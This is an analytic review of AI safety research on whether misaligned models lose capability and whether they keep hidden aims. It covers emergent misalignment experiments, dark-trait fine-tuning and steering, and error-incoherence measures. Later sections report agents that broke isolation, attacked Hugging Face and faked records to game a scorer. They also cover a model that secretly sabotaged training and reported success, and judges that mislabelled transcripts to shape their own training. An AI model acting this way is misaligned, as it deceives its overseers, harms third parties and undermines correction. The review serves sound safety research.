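Nobody has a count of the spies who escape, but the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales found a way to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, and they came under unusually close scrutiny. Andersen's former clients therefore give some idea of how much fraud there is to find when people look hard. If they committed fraud about as often as similar companies did, then

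usual chance of detection ≈ rate of fraud found at other companies / rate of fraud found at Andersen's former clients

For example, if investigators found fraud at 4% of other companies and 10% of Andersen's former clients, the usual chance of detection would be about 40%. That figure would be too high if the extra scrutiny had missed some fraud, and too low if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies to begin with. Dyck, Morse and Zingales concluded that most corporate fraud goes undetected. Hiding financial fraud is different from leading a double life, so we can't use their estimate to work out how many spies escape, but it does show that a list of known offenders can leave out most offenders.

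Known cases can also make long deception look easier than it is. Governments publish long reviews of people like Montes because they spied for years and did great damage. Someone who agreed to spy but lost their nerve after two months, or who broke down under the strain and quietly resigned, would probably leave no public record. Montes's success at work shows that a person can sustain a long deception without any obvious loss of ability, but we can't infer from it how many others tried and couldn't.

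## Do AI models lose ability when they are made misaligned?

Studies of people have trouble separating the effects of callousness from those of a rough childhood or years in prison, because researchers can't make a person callous and test them before and after. With AI models, researchers can alter a copy and compare it with the original.

Researchers usually make a model misaligned by *fine-tuning* it. A language model first learns from large amounts of text, and its developers then train it to answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training, often on a few thousand examples that the researchers choose. To test whether the content of the examples matters, they can fine-tune another copy of the model on good answers to the same questions.

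### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated subjects *emergent misalignment*. They have since produced it by training models on wrong medical and financial advice, and on examples of cheating at harmless tasks.

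Loss of ability can look like misalignment. A model that has lost some medical knowledge may recommend a dangerous dose without having changed in any other way. Domingues and colleagues therefore use the term "emergent misalignment" only when the change in behaviour doesn't come from a loss of ability.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models (ones that anyone can download) on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. One of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, had to finish a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it wrote "end the friendship", but after training on insecure code, it described making the person beg for their life and then shooting them. Even affected models often behave normally. Three models in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gave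 misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time on subjects outside their training.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were generally easier to corrupt. Across 13 models, size and misalignment correlated at 0.67, and the only two open models with consistent misalignment both had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. This counts against the idea that bad behaviour and low ability naturally go together, since weak models should then be the easiest to corrupt. However, Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size among smaller models, and size is only a rough guide to ability.

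*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports another hint that competence helps misalignment spread. The researchers trained a small model on artificial tasks, then taught it the "misaligned" answers to one task. The change spread further if the model had already learned that task well. But the comparison covered only six tasks, and the "misaligned" answers were arbitrary alternatives that could not hurt anyone.

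Affected models also tend to learn the narrow task before the wider misalignment appears. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the affected models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding task at the last point where they still behaved normally outside that task. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the wider misalignment to overtraining and recommend stopping training early.

### Test scores before and after

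Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, which gave them 104 altered models. They tested these on up to 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject of each model's training. Two AI judges scored the answers. To compare behaviours that were already common with ones that were rare, the researchers measured how much of the remaining room for bad behaviour each model used up:

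rise = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that went from 20% bad answers to 60% would have a rise of 0.5.

They measured ability with science questions, school mathematics problems and a test of how well the models follow instructions. A program can check the answers to all three, so these scores don't depend on an AI judge. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets, with the last two columns in percentage points. Most model names include the size in billions of parameters.

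| Model | Rise in bad behaviour | Change in ability | Change in share of answers that made sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | -6.7 | -23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | -1.7 | -11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | -26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | -14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | -5.9 | -16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | -12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | -0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | -0.1 |

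Ability changed by at most 1.7 points in six models and fell by about six points in the other two. The average loss was 1.4 points, while models trained on good answers gained 0.1. So the bad examples reduced ability, but the loss was small compared with the change in behaviour.

The eight models show no clear link between becoming misaligned and losing ability. Ministral became the most misaligned and lost the most ability, as one would expect if misalignment reduced ability. But Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much with only a moderate rise in bad behaviour, and Llama-3.3-70B became the second most misaligned but lost only 1.7 points. The correlation between the rise in bad behaviour and the change in ability is about -0.66 across all eight models and -0.24 without Ministral. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from chance.

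Domingues and colleagues worried more that lost ability was causing the bad answers. A model that forgets a fact will fail a question about it, and a judge may count the error as misbehaviour. For the four behaviours where this could happen, they compared the changes in behaviour and ability across their altered models. The correlations ranged from -0.27 to -0.04, so lost ability can explain only a little of the misbehaviour.

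Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance. All eight models are also much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. The two newest, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed the least, so the results for older models may not carry over to stronger ones.

### Answers that make less sense

Domingues and colleagues also measured what they call coherence. A judge rated whether each answer showed an understanding of the question and made sense, which is much narrower than whether a model keeps its abilities and aims over time. Coherent answers became rarer in every model, though only slightly in two.

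The researchers treat the loss of coherence as a side effect of fine-tuning because the models that became least coherent were not always the most misaligned. Qwen3-8B had the largest fall in coherence but only a moderate rise in bad behaviour, while Ministral changed a lot on both measures.

The table only partly supports this argument. Across all eight models, the rise in bad behaviour and the loss of coherence correlate at about 0.73. Much of that comes from the two newest models, which barely changed on either measure, and the correlation among the other six is 0.39. The two measures probably correlate because fine-tuning altered some models more than others, and larger alterations affected both. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, the fine-tuning method left a large part of the network unchanged.

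This would make incoherence a side effect of training, but the malicious content could still have added to it. The models trained on good answers offer a better test. If their answers also stopped making sense about as often, the malicious content could not be the cause.

Short tests can miss a fall in coherence. Qwen3-8B gained a point in ability, but the share of its answers that made sense fell by 26.5 points. It could still solve a mathematics problem, but it gave incoherent answers far more often on open questions. This would impair an AI system working alone for a day more than its test scores suggest.

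Gemma-4-31B is the best evidence that a model can behave worse without becoming less capable. Its rise on deception was 0.425, while its ability and coherence hardly changed. That rise amounts to only about 12 percentage points, because the model was already deceptive in 70% of the relevant answers before fine-tuning.

Deception is also one of the behaviours that AI judges assess least reliably. Domingues and colleagues compared two AI judges' ratings with a person's, scoring agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The judges averaged about 0.6 over all behaviours but only 0.44 and 0.36 on deception. They agreed with each other more closely, at 0.80 overall, so they may share some mistakes. Some of the disagreements may also be the person's errors, since only one person did the rating.

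### Corrupted knowledge and changed disposition

A doctor might give harmful advice because they learned false medicine, or because they want the patient to suffer. The first doctor would do badly on a medical exam, but the second might do very well. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to produce both kinds of fault in AI models.

The researchers fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on questions about health, careers and car maintenance. They trained some copies on wrong advice and others on answers in the voice of an openly evil assistant. In one example, a user asks about ankle pain after cold showers. The evil answer correctly mentions poor circulation, inflammation and nerve trouble but then urges the user to ignore the pain and let it get worse, so a model can learn malice from answers like this without learning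 false medical information.

Su and colleagues then gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Wrong advice, which corrupted the models' knowledge, lowered scores across subject areas. The evil character changed their disposition instead, and it produced much more misalignment while leaving scores almost unchanged. The models that learned from wrong advice showed almost no misalignment, partly because the judge counted only clear malice or support for illegal or unethical acts.

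The evil models could also use their abilities for harm. With prompts that suited their new character, they gave usable help with 76% and 81% of malicious requests, compared with 1% and 0% for the original models. Vague promises to help did not count. But a single AI judge decided what was usable, and nobody tested the instructions.

The larger study by Domingues and colleagues makes the contrast look less tidy. These are average changes in test scores over their eight models, in percentage points:

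| Training data | Science | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil character | -4.1 | -6.1 | +0.4 |
| Wrong legal advice | -10.6 | -5.6 | -0.3 |
| Wrong financial advice | -4.1 | -4.6 | -0.8 |
| Wrong medical advice | -4.4 | +1.5 | -0.2 |
| Wrong careers advice | -0.5 | -3.1 | +0.4 |
| Wrong mathematics | -0.3 | -22.6 | +0.7 |
| Insecure code | -0.4 | -2.6 | -0.6 |

The evil character reduced mathematical ability more than wrong careers advice did, so changing a model's disposition can reduce its ability. The averages include the two models that lost the most ability overall, which may account for some of this difference. The loss also depends on the fine-tuning method. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports no significant loss of general ability in four models that researchers had made unsafe, but finds lower scores with LoRA, which saves compute by training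 a small add-on instead of the whole network. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA. Some scores in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* even rose, perhaps because safety training had suppressed abilities that the unsafe models recovered.

A lower score doesn't prove that a model has lost knowledge, either. People sometimes do badly on tests because they don't try, and a model trained to give wrong answers may keep giving them on tests. This could easily explain the fall of 22.6 points after training on wrong mathematics. It may also explain why training on wrong legal advice lowered science scores so much, since it is unlikely to make a model forget chemistry.

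Researchers could separate the two explanations by retraining the models on good answers about another subject. Askin and colleagues found that retraining on good answers from almost any combination of subject and task they tested removed most emergent misalignment. If a little retraining on sports advice also restored a model's science scores, the model must have kept its knowledge of science.

### Models trained on personality questionnaires

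*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI models on some of the same tests. First, 318 adults recruited online filled in questionnaires on dark traits and empathy. They also gambled, judged moral dilemmas, chose whether to lie for money and played a game about secretly taking control of a computer system. Because of technical problems, only 277 had complete data.

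The researchers then tried to predict each dark trait from everything else they had measured. They could explain about 54% of the differences in psychopathy, mainly from weak emotional responses to other people's suffering, and 26% of the differences in Machiavellianism. More Machiavellian people were more willing to approve of harm that served a greater good. Narcissists seemed to lie more and claimed to understand feelings better. But these links are weak, because the predictions for narcissism were worse than guessing the average for everyone.

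Measures of skill did little to predict any dark trait. The quality of people's gambling decisions barely helped, and how long they held control in the computer game didn't help at all. The larger studies of people also found little connection between callousness and performance.

Lulla and colleagues say the main link between the dark traits is *affective dissonance*, the wrong emotional response to others, such as enjoying their pain. It was the best predictor of overall darkness, but a lack of sympathy was more central in their analysis of how all the traits connect.

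For the second part, they fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in eight ways each, making 56 altered models. The training data were just questionnaire items with extreme answers, such as strongly disagreeing that honesty is always the best policy. The Machiavellian versions learned from only 36 items. Other versions learned narcissistic answers, psychopathic answers or all three kinds, and four "light" versions of each model learned the opposite answers.

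The altered models then took tests with different questions:

| Measure | Original models | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 |
| Claimed understanding of feelings (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
| Affective dissonance (1 to 5, low is darker) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 |
| Approved of harm with little benefit | 22% | 54% | 40% | 50% |
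| Approved of harm for a greater good | 50% | 71% | 68% | 71% |
| Selfish lies (out of 3) | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

Training on a few dozen opinions was therefore enough to change what the models chose in moral dilemmas and in games that rewarded lying. Many of the training items were themselves about lying, cheating or exploiting people, so the models did not have to generalize far. The changes were not very specific, since every dark version scored higher on Machiavellianism than on the other two traits. The models were also told to simulate personality profiles for research, so they may have been playing a part.

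The models' scores for understanding other people's feelings stayed level or rose, which resembles how some callous people recognise feelings without sharing them. But these scores are self-reported, and a model that has learned to describe itself as extraordinary will probably also describe itself as perceptive, whether or not it reads people well.

Lulla and colleagues did not test general ability. They acknowledge that the fine-tuned models were of limited general use and followed instructions poorly, because they had adapted too closely to the short answers in their training. The light versions were trained on answers in the same format, so if they lost as much ability as the dark versions, the dark traits were not responsible for the loss.

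### Turning up dark traits inside a model

Unlike fine-tuning, which changes a model permanently, *steering* changes its internal activity only while it answers. In *Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026), researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B with a tool that breaks the model's activity into many simpler patterns, called features. They had the model respond to questionnaire items as a manipulative person and as a kind one, then strengthened the three features that differed most between the two. These concerned manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences.

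The steered model became more exploitative. On a five-point scale, its willingness to report a colleague's error for personal advantage rose from 2 to 4, as did its willingness to take credit for a team's work. Its callousness score rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while its claimed understanding of feelings fell only from 3.92 to 3.50.

Steering raised the model's affective dissonance score from 1.25 to 2.33, whereas the score fell in the questionnaire experiment. Both changes are towards a darker personality, because the two papers score the trait in opposite directions. Subtracting Berg and Lulla's scores from 6 puts them on the other paper's scale, where steering lowered the score from 4.75 to 3.67. This is a much smaller change than the fall from 4.64 to 2.39 in the Machiavellian models.

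Berg and Lulla report that steering had no effect on deception. The model still refused to hide a car's defect from a buyer or to let a colleague take the blame for its own mistake. In a game that rewarded lying, it sent exactly the same messages with and without steering. Berg and Lulla suggest that developers have trained models especially hard against lying, and that other antisocial behaviour is therefore easier to bring out.

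The game is weak evidence for this because the model's messages stayed the same even when the researchers told it to be deeply Machiavellian, so the game may not be sensitive enough to detect deception. The questions about the car and the colleague are better evidence because the model's answers became darker under the same instruction.

The result also depends on what counts as deception, because Berg and Lulla put some behavior that many people would call deceptive in other categories. The steered model became more willing to leave a misunderstanding uncorrected when it benefited, which they class as exploitation. It also came to approve of hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, which they class as a moral dilemma.

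The main results, averaged over five runs, include the Machiavellian instruction and two other comparisons:

| Condition | Dark choices (1 to 5) | Self-described dark traits (1 to 5) | Approved of harm with little benefit | Approved of harm for a greater good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.38 | 2.56 | 20% | 20% |
| Steered towards dark traits | 2.15 | 3.31 | 48% | 50% |
| Steered away from dark traits | 1.33 | 2.51 | 40% | 36% |
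| Steered with features chosen by name | 1.33 | 2.96 | 46% | 56% |
| Told to be Machiavellian | 4.83 | 4.66 | 40% | 50% |

Turning up features with names such as "Narcissistic" made the model describe itself as darker but didn't make its choices darker, so a model's description of its own character can be a poor guide to what it will choose. These choices were only ratings of imagined situations, given after the model was told it was taking a personality questionnaire. The model was not tested on real actions, such as reporting a real colleague's error.

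The dilemma results are harder to interpret, because the model approved of harm more often even when the researchers steered it away from dark traits. Perhaps any disturbance to its internal activity makes it less careful about harm. If so, some of the apparently dark behavior in the other conditions may come from the disturbance itself.

Steering harder disrupted the model badly. When Berg and Lulla turned up five features instead of three, the model gave usable answers to only three of the 12 questions about its choices, although it answered 25 of 27 usably on a questionnaire about its traits. These results come from a single run of each test. They also don't show that malice caused the disruption, because turning up five harmless features, such as ones about gardening, might do the same. Testing that would require a comparison with harmless features of equal strength.

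### Able first, misaligned later

Researchers have taken language models that were already capable and made them behave worse. In most of these experiments, the models kept most of their ability, at least on short tests. The experiments don't test whether a model that developed hostile aims early in training could acquire its abilities while holding those aims.

The researchers also induced the misalignment directly, by supplying bad examples or turning up dark features. Neither method necessarily gives a model a goal of its own. A model that gives a cruel answer a third of the time may have picked up a habit of cruelty without gaining a goal that it would plan for.

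An experiment could come closer to testing the case of the malicious student by making one copy of a model malicious and a second copy kind, then teaching both a difficult new skill. If the malicious copy learned just as fast as the kind one and stayed malicious, bad motives would not have held back its learning. It might instead learn fast but become kind along the way, which would mean its ability had outlasted its malicious aims.

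## Do AI systems hold to an aim over long tasks, and what does hiding it cost them?

A scheming AI would have to keep the same aim throughout long tasks, while a model can give one cruel answer without any such persistence. Some researchers doubt that AI systems will keep an aim for that long. On their "hot mess" account, when a very capable AI fails, it will usually act erratically rather than steadily pursue a wrong goal.

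The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed this account in 2023 and tested it with a small survey. Volunteers with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Within each kind of entity, the raters judged the smarter ones less coherent.

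The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have been ranking different things. They may also have mistaken complicated aims for inconsistent ones, since a crow's reasons are harder to follow than a sea anemone's. Sohl-Dickstein accepted both points and added that a smart agent might waste much of its ability and still achieve more than a less capable one. If effectiveness is roughly ability times the share of it directed at one goal, an agent with an ability of 100 that wastes 80% achieves twice as much as one with an ability of 10 that wastes nothing.

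### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions about coherence with a measurement. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and looked at how its errors varied. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is how widely the answers scatter around their own average. For numerical answers, the two add up exactly to the average squared error:

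average of (answer − truth)² = (average answer − truth)² + average of (answer − average answer)²

The first term on the right is bias squared and the second is variance. Nothing else remains, because the answers' deviations from their own average sum to zero. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance's share of the total:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 0 and a model answers four times:

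| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The first two models are equally wrong on average, but the first is wrong in the same way every time, as a system with a fixed wrong goal might be. The researchers used versions of this split suited to probabilities and test results for multiple-choice questions and programming tasks.

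The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The tasks covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. In every setting, errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. For example, when Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked the same question about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time.

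Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Errors were much less consistent in the longer attempts, though accuracy was about the same. But long reasoning may result from confusion rather than cause it. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

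The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving toward it consistently.

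Pooling several attempts makes errors more consistent. Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E but doesn't change the bias. With a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, incoherence is 0.8, but pooling 16 answers cuts the variance to 0.25 and incoherence to 0.2. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect on variance with o4-mini. They point out that an agent acting in the world often can't pool attempts, because it can't undo its actions.

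Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

### Do inconsistent errors rule out a hidden aim?

Critics on AI discussion forums replied that this measure has little to do with whether an agent pursues goals. Incoherence is a share of the error and does not depend on how large the error is. The last model in the table is almost perfect but has the highest possible incoherence, and an AI far more capable than any person could get the same score.

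A good strategy can also look incoherent. A poker player should bluff unpredictably, and a burglar who tries the door one night and the window the next has the same aim both nights.

The most important objection for scheming is that a schemer makes few errors while it is hiding. It gives the answers its trainers want, so its aim affects neither the bias nor the variance. One of the researchers replied that a schemer would show up as bias because it would repeatedly cause the same unwanted outcome. That would be true once it began to act on its aim, but until then the measure would not distinguish it from an honest model of equal skill.

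Some critics also thought the result about long tasks was obvious, since people and machines alike make more mistakes on harder work. I­t is less obvious than it sounds. Suppose that every step of a task adds a small pull d in a fixed wrong direction, plus random noise with a standard deviation of s, and that the steps are independent. After n steps the squared bias is n²d² and the variance is ns², which gives

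incoherence = s² / (s² + nd²)

The noise's share of the error falls as the number of steps, n, grows. Even if the pull is only a tenth as strong as the noise, the two contribute equally after 100 steps, and the pull contributes more after that. A model with a weak but steady wrong aim should therefore make more consistent errors on longer tasks, but these models' errors became less consistent. Real tasks are not sums of independent steps, so the formula is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that no steady wrong aim was driving these models' errors on exams and programming problems, where one would hardly expect such an aim.

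One of the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that a phrase like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also acknowledged that parts of the original write-up overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and according to the revised summary, the method can establish little about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

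### Agents that shared an aim for days

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 offers more direct evidence about aims. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must retrieve a secret code from a target program. A mistake had made some exercises impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

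Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

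Most of the agents apparently wanted a passing score. Those with impossible exercises looked for a general way to cheat the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. The investigators had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
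|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

This aim outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the main message board passed its findings to a newcomer with the same exercise and a larger budget. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided up and passed on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer. The newcomer seems to have dropped the attack once its helpers found no link between Hugging Face and the exercises, as one would expect if it cared about the score and not about hacking for its own sake. But its record ends soon afterwards, so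 it may instead have run out of budget.

The agents were also very disorganised. One accidentally impersonated a different agent. Another announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and took the silence as consent. Several confidently predicted events that never happened, and many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The group still kept working towards the same end for about four days, so counting only its missteps would make it look less coherent than it was. Most of the leading agents then stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group had shut them down.

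Having many agents may have made up for some of this unreliability. Other agents quickly debunked one of the false predictions, and when an agent responsible for a shared file disappeared, a teammate put a backup in its place. Pooling answers similarly reduces variance, although agents can also copy each other's mistakes. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% soon joined it.

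Individual agents' aims were less steady than the group's. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. One reasoned, "We should obey collective." These agents had either cared about their fellow agents from the start or picked up a new aim from them within days. If group pressure can change an agent's aim that quickly, it might be as easy to talk the agent out of a harmful aim as into one.

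Ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part. Another blocked a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. A more typical agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched all the records and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

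These events don't fit Hägele and colleagues' description of AI as a distracted machine well, but they do illustrate one of their warnings. If capable AI tends to be erratic, they argue, developers should worry relatively more about *reward hacking*, in which a system pursues whatever earns a high score instead of what its developers meant the score to measure. The agents' apparent aim of passing no matter what is a clear example. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

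The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the activity. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report attributes roughly 5% of the activity to Sol. An unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent" did most of the rest, so its persistence may not be typical. The agents involved were also a small minority of those OpenAI had launched.

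### Simulated sabotage

Simulations let researchers run the same situation many times and vary it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a study with the AI company Anthropic. The laboratory planned training that would reduce a model's capacity for introspection. According to the simulation's files, the AI agent on the project had already objected twice, and the project leader had overruled it.

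In the clearest case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the crucial part of the training do nothing. It reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would restart it. It let the training finish, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked pointed questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never hid any interference, although many interfered openly, for example by putting the job on hold. These rates are imprecise because there were so few runs. Gemini's true rate of hidden sabotage in this scenario could be from about 34% to 74%, and a model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%.

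Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It hid its sabotage in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show that the suspicion affected whether it hid the sabotage. Test awareness is still a reason for caution, since OpenAI reports that it has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

These runs are weaker evidence of persistence than their backstory suggests. Gemini read in the files that it had worked on the project for two months and had objected before, but it had no such past. It read about those objections and acted on them within one session, which shows initiative but not that it could hold to a plan for two months.

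### Labels that depended on their consequences

Another experiment by Lynch and colleagues better tests whether an aim lies behind a model's errors. They asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction either to support mass surveillance or to help with an experiment meant to distress AI systems. Each model only had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction, and since Claude plainly had not, "compliant" was always the wrong label.

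The researchers varied what they told the judge about the label's use. In the standard version, the developer would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way, so an honest label would discourage such refusals. In the reversed version, the developer would train against "compliant" transcripts instead. They also tried the standard version with a stricter definition of compliance, and with an explicit option to decline. These are the shares of 90 judgements in which two Claude models gave the wrong label:

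| Version | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Reversed | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Standard, stricter definition | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Standard, with an option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

Only the effect of a wrong answer changed between versions, while the transcripts and the right answer stayed the same. A model that had merely misunderstood the question should have made about as many mistakes in the reversed version. Some judges acknowledged the refusal in their written reasoning, then explained that an honest label would train away behaviour they considered right.

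Measuring how consistently Opus 4.8 made errors could not have revealed its aim. The wrong labels would look like a strong bias in the standard version, and the model would look almost free of error in the reversed version. Comparing the two versions reveals the aim because they differ in what an error would achieve.

The judges were protecting refusals to do harm, so their aim was not cruel. They could also legitimately decline, and under the stricter definition Mythos Preview mostly did. Models from other companies gave the wrong label in at most 14.4% of standard judgements, but the researchers had chosen transcripts that bear on Claude models' values. Each judgement was a single response, so the experiment shows that a model will act on an aim, but not how long it would keep that aim.

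### Reasoning about training

The judges knew from their instructions that their labels would feed into training. A schemer would have to think of its own training unprompted. Højmark and Newman (2026) found that one model occasionally does this, as they report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, and were reading transcripts of routine tests when they noticed it. GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more likely later. The tests did not mention training or future models.

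Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. It can help a model's aims persist. Training normally changes those aims whether or not the model has a view about it, but a model that foresees the change can choose its behaviour to prevent it, as Hubinger and colleagues' robot on the grid does.

GLM-5.3 seems to have used the reasoning to protect aims that it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning would serve a harmful aim equally well. Their best guess, given in a longer account, is that it grew out of a habit of thinking about how to earn reward during training. If so, a model could acquire this part of scheming before it had any long-term aim to protect. Controlling a training update is also harder than thinking about one, because the model would have to predict correctly which behaviour its trainers will reward and how that reward will change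 it.

### The cost of hiding an aim

Carlsmith points out that a schemer uses some of its reasoning on its hidden aim, so training that rewards good answers reached with little reasoning should favour an honest model. In Carlsmith's toy example, this extra reasoning takes ten steps out of 10,000, or 0.1%, but the same ten steps would be 5% of a 200-step task.

Direct measurements of how much hiding an aim impairs a model's work are hard to find. Researchers would need to compare the work of two equally skilled copies of a model, only one of which had a hidden aim, under the same limit on reasoning. The incident and the simulations provide only indirect evidence, and it is mixed.

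The labelling experiment suggests that working through a conflict of aims can take a lot of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 only had to read a transcript and choose between two labels, but with an initial limit of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), it often ran out before giving a label. When Lynch and colleagues raised the limit to 32,000 tokens, nearly all of these failures disappeared and the share of wrong labels rose from 50.0% to 74.4%. Apparently, about a quarter of the judgements would have been wrong labels if the lower limit had not cut them off.

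But the model was weighing its options openly, so the extra reasoning came from the dilemma, not from secrecy. A schemer that had already settled its priorities might not deliberate at all. Comparing how long the judges reasoned in the standard and reversed versions would show how much reasoning the conflict added.

Gemini hid its sabotage with little effort. It made one small change and left one fact out of a routine report, and the training job ran normally. Montes, the American analyst who spied for Cuba, also made her deception easier by telling few outright lies. Gemini's secret lasted only until someone asked the right questions. To answer them falsely, it would have had to invent a story and keep it consistent with the project's records.

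For OpenAI's agents, by contrast, hiding the cheating took more work than the cheating itself. Within hours they worked out the secret codes for all their exercises. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, because they believed the scorer would read their records and reject any code they had not obtained as intended. More than 15% of the leading coordinator's assignments were about altering those records. Some agents disabled their own systems while experimenting with these alterations, and probably lost any chance of passing. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries, all of them small tests.

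OpenAI never set up the check the agents feared, so the agents could apparently have submitted the codes and passed. How much concealment hindered them depended on how closely they thought someone was watching. An overcautious schemer may waste much of its effort, while one that underestimates its supervisors will work efficiently until they catch it.

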